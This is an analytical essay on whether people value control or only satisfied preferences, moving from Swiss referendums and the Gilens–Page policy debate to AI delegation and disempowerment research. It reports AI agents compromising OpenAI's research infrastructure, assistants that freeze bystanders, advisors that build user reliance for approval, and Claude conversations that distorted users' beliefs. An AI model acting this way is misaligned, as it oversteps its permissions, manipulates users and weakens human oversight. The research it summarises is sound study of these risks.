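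Frey and Stutzer also looked at whether people used their rights. Neither a canton's turnout in 45 national ballots nor the number of ballots it held was clearly associated with a procedural benefit. They conclude that people value having the rights more than exercising them. This resembles Pettit's virtual control, in which someone lets an arrangement run but could step in. Frey and Stutzer add that the turnout result doesn't show that voting is worthless to voters, because people who enjoy it may vote while those who don't stay at home, so both groups would be doing what suits them.

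One vote among many thousands almost never decides a cantonal referendum, so a citizen with strong rights has barely more individual influence than a foreigner with none. The Swiss result is therefore not evidence that people benefit from control. If the rights do make citizens more satisfied, the reason is more likely to be their influence as a group, their equal standing or a feeling of being heard. Frey and Stutzer suggest that the rights give people a feeling of self-determination and influence, but answers to the life satisfaction question don't show which explanation is right.

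### How much say people want over AI

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI in their healthcare between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 53 per cent answered "not too much" or "none" when asked how much say they thought they had in whether their providers use AI. Asked which statement came closer to their views, 63 per cent said they would like more say, and 21 per cent said they were comfortable with the say they had.

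A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults about AI in their lives generally. Fifty-seven per cent said they had little or no control over whether it was used, and 61 per cent wanted more control, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Pew's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) reports that few of the AI experts surveyed said they had much control either. Knowing about the technology therefore doesn't seem to give people much power over its use.

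The figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show whether the desire for control has grown, because the questions were worded differently. In 2025, Pew asked how much control people had over *whether* AI is used in their lives, and then how they felt about their control over *how* it is used. A woman might accept that her bank will use AI and still want to decide what it does with her data. In the 2026 survey, both questions were about whether providers use AI, but they asked about having "a say". That suggests influence more than control, since a patient has had a say even if her doctor listens to her objections and then overrules them.

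Pew's respondents also didn't have to consider longer waits, higher fees or more forms when they said they wanted more control. In the laboratory, by contrast, some people gave up money to keep a decision, and the Deepwater respondents had to consider a tax. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 73 per cent would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, so many of those who want more control are also willing to hand some of the work to AI.

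People may want a say because they expect it to lead to better results. In the 2026 survey, 36 per cent thought using AI for things like diagnosis would make patients' health worse, and 37 per cent thought it would make patients' health better. Someone in the first group might want a say only so that she can refuse the use of AI.

Other questions in the 2025 survey come closer to isolating a concern with process. Pew asked half the sample to imagine liking a painting and later learning that AI had made it. Forty-nine per cent said they would like it less, and 48 per cent said their view wouldn't change. Pew asked the other half the same question about a song, and 38 per cent said they would like it less, while 58 per cent said their view wouldn't change. The painting looks the same as before, so those who would like it less must care about something besides how it looks.

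Pew also asked people to imagine that a doctor had given them a promising treatment and that they later found out AI had recommended it. Forty-five per cent would feel worse about what the doctor told them, 13 per cent would feel better and 41 per cent wouldn't change their view. This question is harder to interpret than the one about the painting, because the source of a medical recommendation is also evidence about whether the treatment will work.

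Many patients would accept AI if a person checks its work. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 52 per cent were open to AI translating for patients if a human did the final review, and another 26 per cent were open to it translating on its own. Only 5 per cent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 per cent wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

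A preference for human review is a process preference, but someone other than the patient makes the final decision. A hospital that has a radiologist check every scan satisfies a patient's preference for human review even if nobody asked her about it. She may not find out, either, since 46 per cent of Americans aren't sure whether their doctors have ever used AI in their care.

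## Policy records and the preferences of citizens

Surveys can measure what people want, but not whether they get it or whether their wanting it affects the outcome. Political scientists have tried to answer both questions by comparing decades of American opinion polls with what the government later did.

Suppose average and affluent citizens agree about 80 of 100 proposed policies, and the government always does what the affluent want. Average citizens then get their way 80 times without having any influence, which voting researchers call luck. A government that always did what average citizens wanted would make the same decisions on those 80 policies, so one could tell the two governments apart only by the other 20.

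### Gilens and Page's regression

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose preferences affect policy in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. From respondents' answers and incomes, Gilens estimated support for each change at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent "economic elites". He also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups. A change counted as adopted if the government made it in full within four years of the survey.

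Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how closely an outcome follows each of several factors when the others stay fixed:

adoption = a + b₁ × average support + b₂ × affluent support + b₃ × interest groups' position + error

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how strongly each factor predicts adoption. Gilens and Page estimated them separately and then together.

| | Each estimated alone | All estimated together |
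|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Considered alone, average citizens' support for a policy predicts its adoption quite well. But among policies that the affluent and interest groups support equally, average citizens' support hardly affects the chance of adoption. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens get the policies they favour only because the affluent, who have the influence, happen to favour them too. Gilens calls this "democracy by coincidence". Average citizens could still get what they want often under this explanation.

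The two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly in step. Some of this correlation could come from the surveys, since a leading question can raise support at every income level. Gilens and Page compared 116 sets of similar questions and attributed 17 per cent of the groups' shared variation to such errors. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.78. They made the correction because an ordinary regression gave results they considered implausible.

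### Bashir's simulation

Bashir (2015) doubted that this method could separate the influence of two groups that agree so often. He simulated datasets in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. The method estimated the coefficient as essentially zero in more than 20 per cent of trials.

Gilens replied that a high correlation makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that the standard errors, 0.08 for each income group, already allow for this. He also found a problem in the simulation, which had generated about 50,000 artificial datasets and kept only the 5 per cent in which each group's separate association with policy was close to the real one. In those datasets, the estimates for average citizens had a mean of 0.11. When Gilens removed this filter and stopped forcing the simulated outcomes to be yes or no, fewer than 1 per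 cent of the estimates were near zero.

Gilens is right about the filter. The simulation kept only the datasets that resembled the real one in each group's separate association with policy outcomes and in the correlations between the groups. Together, these determine the coefficients in the joint regression, so the filter made a small coefficient for average citizens very likely.

But Gilens assumes in his reply that the correction for survey error is sound. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, the political scientist Peter Enns (2026) reports that the results change considerably with the size of the correction, and argues that Gilens and Page's correction is almost certainly too large.

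Some of Bashir's other criticisms don't depend on his simulation. The regression explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines policy. Swapping the coefficients for average and affluent citizens barely affects how many policy changes it predicts. The dataset also includes at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, each of which counts as a separate victory for the affluent.

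### Who wins when the groups disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted policy outcomes instead of using the regression. Majorities of average citizens and of the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6 per cent). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and average citizens 87 times (47 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

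These figures contradict Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites. They are weaker evidence about influence, because most proposals fail and average citizens opposed the proposal in 107 of the 185 disagreements. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals. If it had picked those 60 at random, average citizens could have expected to win about 98 times. They won 87 times, so a win rate close to one half doesn't mean that the groups had equal influence.

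Adoption rates are more informative. Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 per cent of those that only average citizens favoured. Bashir reports that it adopted 23 per cent of the changes that neither group favoured, and that it adopted 588 changes in total. Subtracting the changes adopted in these three categories from that total implies that the government adopted about 39 per cent of the changes that both groups favoured.

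| Share of proposals adopted | Most affluent citizens in favour | Most affluent citizens opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Most average citizens in favour** | about 39% | 26% |
| **Most average citizens opposed** | 37% | 23% |

Adoption rises by about 14 percentage points from the right column to the left, but by only 2 or 3 from the bottom row to the top. This simple count, which doesn't correct for survey error, gives results similar to those of Gilens and Page's regression. But there are so few disagreements that each effect has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and repeated questions, such as those about NAFTA, make the uncertainty larger. Average citizens might have had no effect, or more than half the effect of the affluent.

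The table also shows that average citizens gained much less from agreeing with the affluent than they did in the example of 100 policies. When both groups wanted a change, they usually didn't get it within four years. Over all 1,779 policies, average citizens got their way about 53 per cent of the time and the affluent about 54 per cent, which is surprisingly low for the affluent if they controlled the government.

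### Two governments with the same record

In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by another method, keeping only the policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these, support at the 90th income percentile predicted adoption (coefficient 0.46), but support at the 10th percentile didn't (0.02). Enns argues that this method can hide real influence.

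A small invented record shows how. It contains four kinds of proposal, in equal numbers.

| Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 40% |

Overall, support among the poor seems to make no difference. The government adopts 40 per cent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them (the rate at 50 per cent support is the average of two rows, 50 and 30). But adoption rises with support among the poor within the top two rows, where the affluent like the proposals more than the poor do, and within the bottom two, where the poor like them more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

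Two different governments could have produced this record. The first ignores the poor, and its chance of adopting a proposal is 15 per cent plus half the percentage of affluent people who support it. The second gives both groups equal weight. Its chance of adopting a proposal is 10 per cent plus a quarter of each group's percentage of support, with another 10 points if support is higher among the affluent. These extra points might come from business lobbying or from legislators' own opinions. For the first row, the first formula gives 15 + 25 = 40, and the second gives 10 + 7.5 + 12.5 + 10 = 40. The two formulas also give matching results for the other rows.

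Real gaps in support vary more than these, which should help to tell the two governments apart, but Enns found they don't vary enough. He simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor but gave a head start to proposals the affluent liked more. Gilens's method, applied to the simulated data, typically gave coefficients of 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, almost exactly the same as in the real data. When Enns allowed for the head start in the real data, the coefficients became 0.31 for the rich and 0.33 for the poor.

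This doesn't show that the poor had influence. In another simulation, Enns had the government respond only to the affluent, and he used a method that avoids Simpson's paradox. The estimates were 0.32 for the affluent and 0.31 for the poor, although the poor had no influence. He therefore concludes that Gilens's data can't show whose preferences policy follows.

It is also unclear whether the head start benefits the affluent. Enns gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, which 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported. Support was higher among the affluent, but most of them still opposed the cut, so a better chance of passing made both groups less likely to get what most of their members wanted.

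Enns thinks these data can at least show whether policy follows the public as a whole. In his regression, the public's support predicted adoption at least as well as the positions of business groups did. But the public's support correlates at 0.99 with that of average citizens and at 0.95 with that of the affluent, so a government that followed only the affluent would still seem to follow the public as a whole.

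### Influence that the record misses

Nobody can change what the whole middle class wants and then check whether policy follows. Several factors that researchers haven't measured could produce the patterns in the record.

Politicians can shape opinion before they act. Gilens's surveys came before the policy decisions he matched them with, so his results can't be due to people coming to like laws that had already passed. But a president may settle on a plan and campaign for it before any pollster asks about it. Public support would then predict adoption even if the president would have gone ahead without that support, as the council did with its park. And if affluent people follow political news more closely, such campaigns may change their minds more, and the president's influence on them would appear in the regression as their influence on policy.

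Voters may also have influence that no single policy reveals. Suppose a party drops a plan to cut pensions because it expects to lose the next election over it. Voters have exercised something like Pettit's virtual control, but pollsters may never ask about a plan that nobody proposes in public. There is some evidence that elections matter. *Congress Really, Truly Doesn't Care About the Middle Class* (Mother Jones, 2012) described a chart by Gilens in which middle-income voters had moderate influence in election years, though still less than the well-off. An average over all years would partly hide this. But rich donors and companies can also keep proposals off the agenda, so the missing plans conceal their influence as well as that of ordinary voters.

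The affluent people in these studies may be lucky themselves. A family at the 90th income percentile in 2022 had an income of just over $155,000, which Enns notes two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, whom their data don't cover. If so, the two teachers may also be getting the policies they want only because much richer people want them.

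Researchers can learn more when something changes a group's power without directly changing what people want. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) studied the effects of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that made it easier for the wealthy to finance political campaigns. Afterwards, the share of all campaign money that came from the top 1 per cent of donors was 2.7 times as large. Legislators' votes became more responsive to the preferences of the wealthy and less responsive to those of the less affluent, especially on fiscal bills and on bills that divided rich and poor. Similarity between the two groups' opinions is less likely to explain this shift if that similarity stayed constant. But Republicans also won the House of Representatives in 2010, and the change of party could explain part of the shift.

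Studies from other countries could also help, because private money plays a smaller part in politics in much of Europe. Following Gilens's approach, Wouter Schakel (2021) studied the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen (2022) studied Norway. Enns reports that such studies also find stark differences in responsiveness between the affluent and everyone else. If those differences are real, campaign donations can't be the whole explanation. Enns thinks Simpson's paradox could be misleading these researchers too, and he cites other work, including a 2020 study by Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, in which policy sometimes fits the preferences of middle-income or even low-income people better.

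### How much coincidence is worth

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that average citizens are quite well represented even if Gilens and Page are right that these citizens have almost no influence of their own. Even where average citizens and the affluent differ in how much they support policies, the policies that average citizens like most are typically also the ones the affluent like most. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians followed average citizens and ignored the affluent.

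Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, pointing out that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. He calculated that if average citizens had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1 per cent of all the proposals.

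Someone who cares only about whether people's preferences are satisfied can take some comfort that average citizens do nearly as well as the affluent, since neither group gets its way much more than half the time. But 20 outcomes may matter more than their number suggests, because a count gives a trade agreement the same weight as a minor rule change. Branham and colleagues found that when the affluent won a change over average citizens' objections, it was conservative in 15 cases and liberal in 8, including access to the abortion pill RU-486. In 22 years, average citizens never won a conservative change over the objections of the affluent. Small differences like these can add up, since many laws stay in force long after the vote.

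Critics of democracy by coincidence also object that average citizens get what they want only while the affluent happen to agree with them. This complaint doesn't depend on how many outcomes would have been different. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 policies in 100, and then a recession hits average citizens much harder and reduces this to 60. Under a government that always follows the affluent, average citizens would get their way on 60 policies instead of 90, and they could do nothing about it. Under a government that follows average citizens, they would get their way on all 100 both before and after the recession. Before the recession, the two governments' records differ on only 10 policies, so average citizens may not notice that their government follows the affluent until the groups start to disagree more often.

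## Arguments, models and usage records from AI-run processes

When a government follows the preferences of the affluent, average citizens get the policies they want as long as the two groups agree. People who hand work over to AI systems may also get the results they want from a process they don't run. How secure those results are depends on which decisions people keep and whether they could take back the rest.

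AI companies already delegate much of their own work in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, for every day they worked themselves, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which do tasks such as writing and running code. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

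OpenAI's staff are therefore a little like the patient who consents to an operation and leaves the technique to the surgeon. They decide whether a piece of research happens, and the agents decide much of how it is done. This division is only partial, since people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. All these figures come from OpenAI, which describes its methods as preliminary.

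People who let others choose the means usually still care what those means are. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A researcher who asks for a test result presumably wants it without a break-in, so a result that agents get by breaking in doesn't satisfy her preference. The pause resembles Pettit's virtual control, but people can intervene in an arrangement only once they learn that it no longer suits them.

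### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this kind of influence over whole societies without any AI system seizing power. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' reliance on human work matters more, though it is less visible.

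Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and customers have money mainly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. If AI systems could do the same work better and more cheaply, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

States also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. It also relied on police officers, who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "rentier states", which live largely on income from resources such as oil, and so need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

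Pettit's generous ruler was also rich from oil. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such generosity would last, since a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects loses little by neglecting them.

On their account, nobody has to intend any of this. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy coffee again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

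The historical evidence makes this plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is. Many governments also look after people who will never work again, such as pensioners, so needing people's labour can't be the only reason to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and have working relatives who would object if they were neglected. Nobody has observed a society that needs hardly any human labour, so we can't tell how much of the good treatment would continue in one.

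### Whether people could live well without control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In "relative disempowerment", people may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. They accept that relative disempowerment might not lower anyone's quality of life below today's level, and that an AI-run state might have less crime and better public services. They still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they choose.

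Someone who thinks that welfare consists of satisfied preferences could disagree. If the resources go to the ends people would have chosen, those ends are met, and people lose only their say in how the resources are directed. That loss matters to anyone who wants such a say, and most Americans told Pew in 2025 that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. But a person might willingly give up her say in how a hospital runs if the hospital then treated her sooner. Cohen's villagers, who escaped malaria because somebody else drained the swamp, would also be living well on this view.

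This defence of a well-run society doesn't address the main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that such a society might not stay well run. That risk should worry even people who see no value in control itself.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions whether societies would drift into this position. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict and organized resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it fails. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

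Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether laws and culture could restrain an AI-driven economy, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong that restraint would be, which neither paper measures.

People who resist have the best chance of keeping their influence if they act before AI systems can replace them, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's point about expectations suggests that fear of a future loss can move people to act early, though they might still fail. Their resistance would show that many people don't want to live without control, but not that such a life is bad for them.

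### Three systems and a thousand residents

An invented example helps separate the value of control from its usefulness. A town gives each of its 1,000 residents either a garden plot or a gym membership. At first, 400 residents prefer the plot and 600 prefer the gym. The town could use any of three AI systems to decide who gets which.

- System X guesses each resident's preference from fixed records, such as her age and address. It is right for 90 per cent of residents, whichever option they prefer.
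- System Y asks each resident what she wants. Because of mistakes in processing the requests, it delivers the option she asked for only 85 per cent of the time and the other option 15 per cent of the time.
- System Z gives everyone a garden plot and persuades them all to want one.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, counting earlier preferences | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
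| Satisfaction, counting later preferences | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Responsiveness | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under Y, a resident has an 85 per cent chance of getting a plot if she prefers the plot and a 15 per cent chance if she prefers the gym, so Y's responsiveness to her preference is the difference, 0.70. X's responsiveness is zero because it uses her age and address, which would not change if she changed her mind. If X also used her recent purchases, it could respond to a change of mind that might show up in them, so a system can be responsive without asking people what they want.

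Someone who counts only this year's satisfied preferences should choose X over Y, since it satisfies 50 more residents. But if nothing changes for ten years, X will give the wrong thing every year to the same 100 residents, whose tastes are unusual for their age and address. Y will make more mistakes over that time, 1,500 against 1,000, but if each year's mistakes are independent of the last, they will be spread across all residents, each of whom can expect to get the wrong thing in one or two years out of ten.

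X also does worse when people change their minds. Suppose a share s of residents switch, and those for whom X guessed right are just as likely to switch as the others. X is then right for

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

of residents. This falls below Y's 0.85 once s is above 0.0625, so X loses its advantage if just 63 of the 1,000 residents change their minds. Responsiveness can therefore be worth having for the sake of later satisfaction, even to someone who doesn't value it for its own sake.

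The town could also combine the two systems by using X's guess as a default and letting residents ask for a change. If only the 100 residents with the wrong default ask, and the town gets 85 per cent of their requests right, satisfaction rises to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.85) = 0.985. Responsiveness is then 0.85, because a resident always keeps a default she likes and has an 85 per cent chance of replacing one she doesn't. Most residents would never need to do anything, but they would have something like virtual control over the result. They couldn't guarantee it, because the town would still get some requests wrong.

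### When the system changes the preference

System Z satisfies everyone if we count the preferences people end up with, but only 400 residents if we count the ones they began with. Counting each preference for as long as someone holds it may seem fair, but this rule favours Z if the persuasion works quickly and lasts. Suppose Z takes a year to persuade the 600 gym-lovers, who then enjoy their plots for nine years. Average satisfaction over the ten years is (0.4 + 9 × 1.0)/10 = 0.94, which is higher than under X or Y.

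The number also leaves out how Z persuades people. Z might lend them tools and let them find out by trying that they enjoy gardening. That would be close to what Elster called learning, and a gym-lover who came to prefer gardening this way might thank the town. Or Z might falsely tell them that the gym is unsafe. Their new preference would then fail Begon's condition that people should know the relevant facts, although both methods can produce the same satisfaction.

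We can at least detect that Z is changing what people want, by measuring influence in the opposite direction:

P(she comes to prefer the plot | do(the town supplies a plot)) − P(she comes to prefer the plot | do(the town supplies the gym))

This score is 0 for X and Y, which don't change preferences. It is 1 for Z if Z would have persuaded everyone to want the gym if the town had supplied that instead. A high score isn't always a bad sign, since a good music teacher also leads pupils to like what she teaches.

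People's earlier preferences were also subject to outside influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They think we can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. But if a culture can change people's preferences to fit what it offers, we need some standard besides whether those new preferences are satisfied to judge whether the culture is good for them.

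### What an assistant does to bystanders

Unlike the town's systems, which serve every resident, a personal AI assistant usually serves one person. An assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager can make it harder for her colleagues to organize their own work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls people in the colleagues' position bystanders and proposes a way to measure how much control they lose.

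Their measure is "effective empowerment", the amount of information that a person's next few actions carry about the state of the world that follows. Suppose a bystander turns left or right with equal probability. If the two turns lead to different rooms, knowing which way she turned tells us where she ends up, and her empowerment is one bit. If the assistant has blocked a corridor so that both turns lead to the same room, her empowerment is zero. Yang and colleagues add up her empowerment over time, giving less weight to later steps, and call the total J. Then

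disempowerment = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

They prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the trained assistant helps its user at the bystander's expense often enough for her losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, so they ran simulations.

In each simulation, a user and a bystander tried to reach goals on a five-by-five grid, with boxes and walls in the way. Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of those layouts.

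| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bottom row shows how much the assistant's objective matters. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with its user's goal, so it freezes her. They suggest that the other assistant has less to gain from freezing her because it already expects her to move about at random when it calculates the user's empowerment.

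The results also depend on the reference assistant, which acted at random. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left her there because moving the box wouldn't help its user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by chance. The trained assistant would not have made her worse off compared with an assistant that did nothing.

Empowerment does not measure preference satisfaction. An assistant that carried the bystander to her goal whatever she did would reduce her empowerment to zero while giving her what she wanted. Blocking part of the grid could also lower her empowerment, even if she did not want to go there. In the simulations, the goals she reaches indicate her satisfaction better than the information in her movements does.

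Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts tested. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward for reaching goals. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they know of no correct way to set the weights.

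### Advice that a person is free to ignore

The bystander loses control because the assistant gets in her way. Oberman (2026) asks in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* how someone could lose control to an AI system that can only talk. In his example, a driver at first checks the directions an assistant gives her. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

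In Oberman's model, she follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance on the advice changes from one round to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high η even if its advice is sound.

Oberman defines the driver's power as what she can guarantee, judged by her original preferences, if the advisor gives the advice that is worst for her. He connects this definition to Pettit's republican view of freedom. He proves that relying more on the advisor never increases what she can guarantee. The proof assumes that the advisor could recommend anything she might do unaided, and that the advice affects what she does only when she follows it.

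He then measures her loss by comparing what she could have attained alone with what she attains when advised:

loss = value attainable alone − value attained with advice

Suppose a trip is worth 0.7 to her if she picks the route, 1 if she follows good directions and 0 if she follows bad ones, and no trip affects the next. If she follows the advice half the time, she can guarantee an average of only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 per trip, half of what she could guarantee by always picking the route. But her advisor is good, so she gets an average of (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.85. Her loss is 0.7 − 0.85 = −0.15, so the advice has left her better off.

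Oberman's index adds 0.35 for the guarantee she has lost and subtracts 0.50 for the advisor's actual helpfulness. Another term, which is zero in this example, covers lasting changes to her situation, such as a job she has already given up because of bad advice.

An advisor might build reliance without being designed to, if its training rewards approval and people who rely on it more also approve of it more. In one of Oberman's examples, a message that builds reliance loses the advisor 0.1 of approval now, because it is slightly less useful than a plain answer. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and the advisor values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If the session ends after 15 rounds and her reliance then resets, the 14 later rounds add about 0.097 after discounting, so the advisor does better to give the plain answer. With 16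 rounds, the later rounds add about 0.102, and it does better to send the message that builds reliance.

If her reliance never resets or fades, the formulas imply that the advisor does best by sending 64 such messages in a row, until ε is about 0.47. In this example, she values only a hard task and the advice steers her towards an easy one, so the value she can guarantee falls from 1 to about 0.53 per round.

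A safety check at launch can't prevent this, because the messages change how much she relies on the advisor after launch. An outside cap on ε would limit how much of her guarantee she loses, and frequent enough resets would remove the advisor's incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo harm already done. It is also unclear how anyone would cap a person's trust in advice, as opposed to how long an assistant remembers her.

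Oberman's model leaves out two changes that could matter a great deal. It compares the driver with her original unaided self, although she may since have forgotten how to navigate. Oberman also defers changes in people's preferences to future work, so the model doesn't cover an advisor that acts like System Z.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Oberman's model shows what could happen under its assumptions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

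On one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about whether the forest has endangered species, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

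This definition covers neither preference satisfaction nor control in Pettit's sense. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. Someone who values deep friendships can meet both conditions and still have no close friends. They also don't count deference as disempowering in itself, since people can willingly and sensibly defer to others.

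A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user repeatedly asking Claude to make moral judgements for her. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of the ratings checked against human ones were within one level, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The screening step missed slightly over 10 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

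Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

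Sharma and colleagues studied what users thought of such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted against their own values, presumably because many already regretted it.

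A user who gives a thumbs up was pleased, but she may not have got what she wanted. A woman who wants to know whether her colleagues are plotting against her may be grateful to hear that they are, but if they aren't, her preference for knowing the truth is frustrated. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may reflect a real desire to defer, which would fit the laboratory finding that a substantial minority of people would rather not choose. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

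The ratings fit Oberman's assumption that people approve more of an advisor they rely on, but they don't show that training for approval produces disempowering advice. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program trained to score answers as people would and to score helpful, honest and harmless answers higher. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best. Picking answers this way barely changed how often they were disempowering.

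We can't tell from a single transcript how much influence an assistant has or whether it is good for people. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship, replies "perfect" and sends it. She may have made up her mind weeks earlier and only wanted help with the wording, or she may have meant to stay until Claude called her partner toxic. To judge Claude's influence, we would need to know what she would have done if it had answered differently. To judge whether she had kept control, we would need to know whether she would have rejected a draft she disliked. We would also have to follow her life afterwards to tell whether the break-up was good for her.

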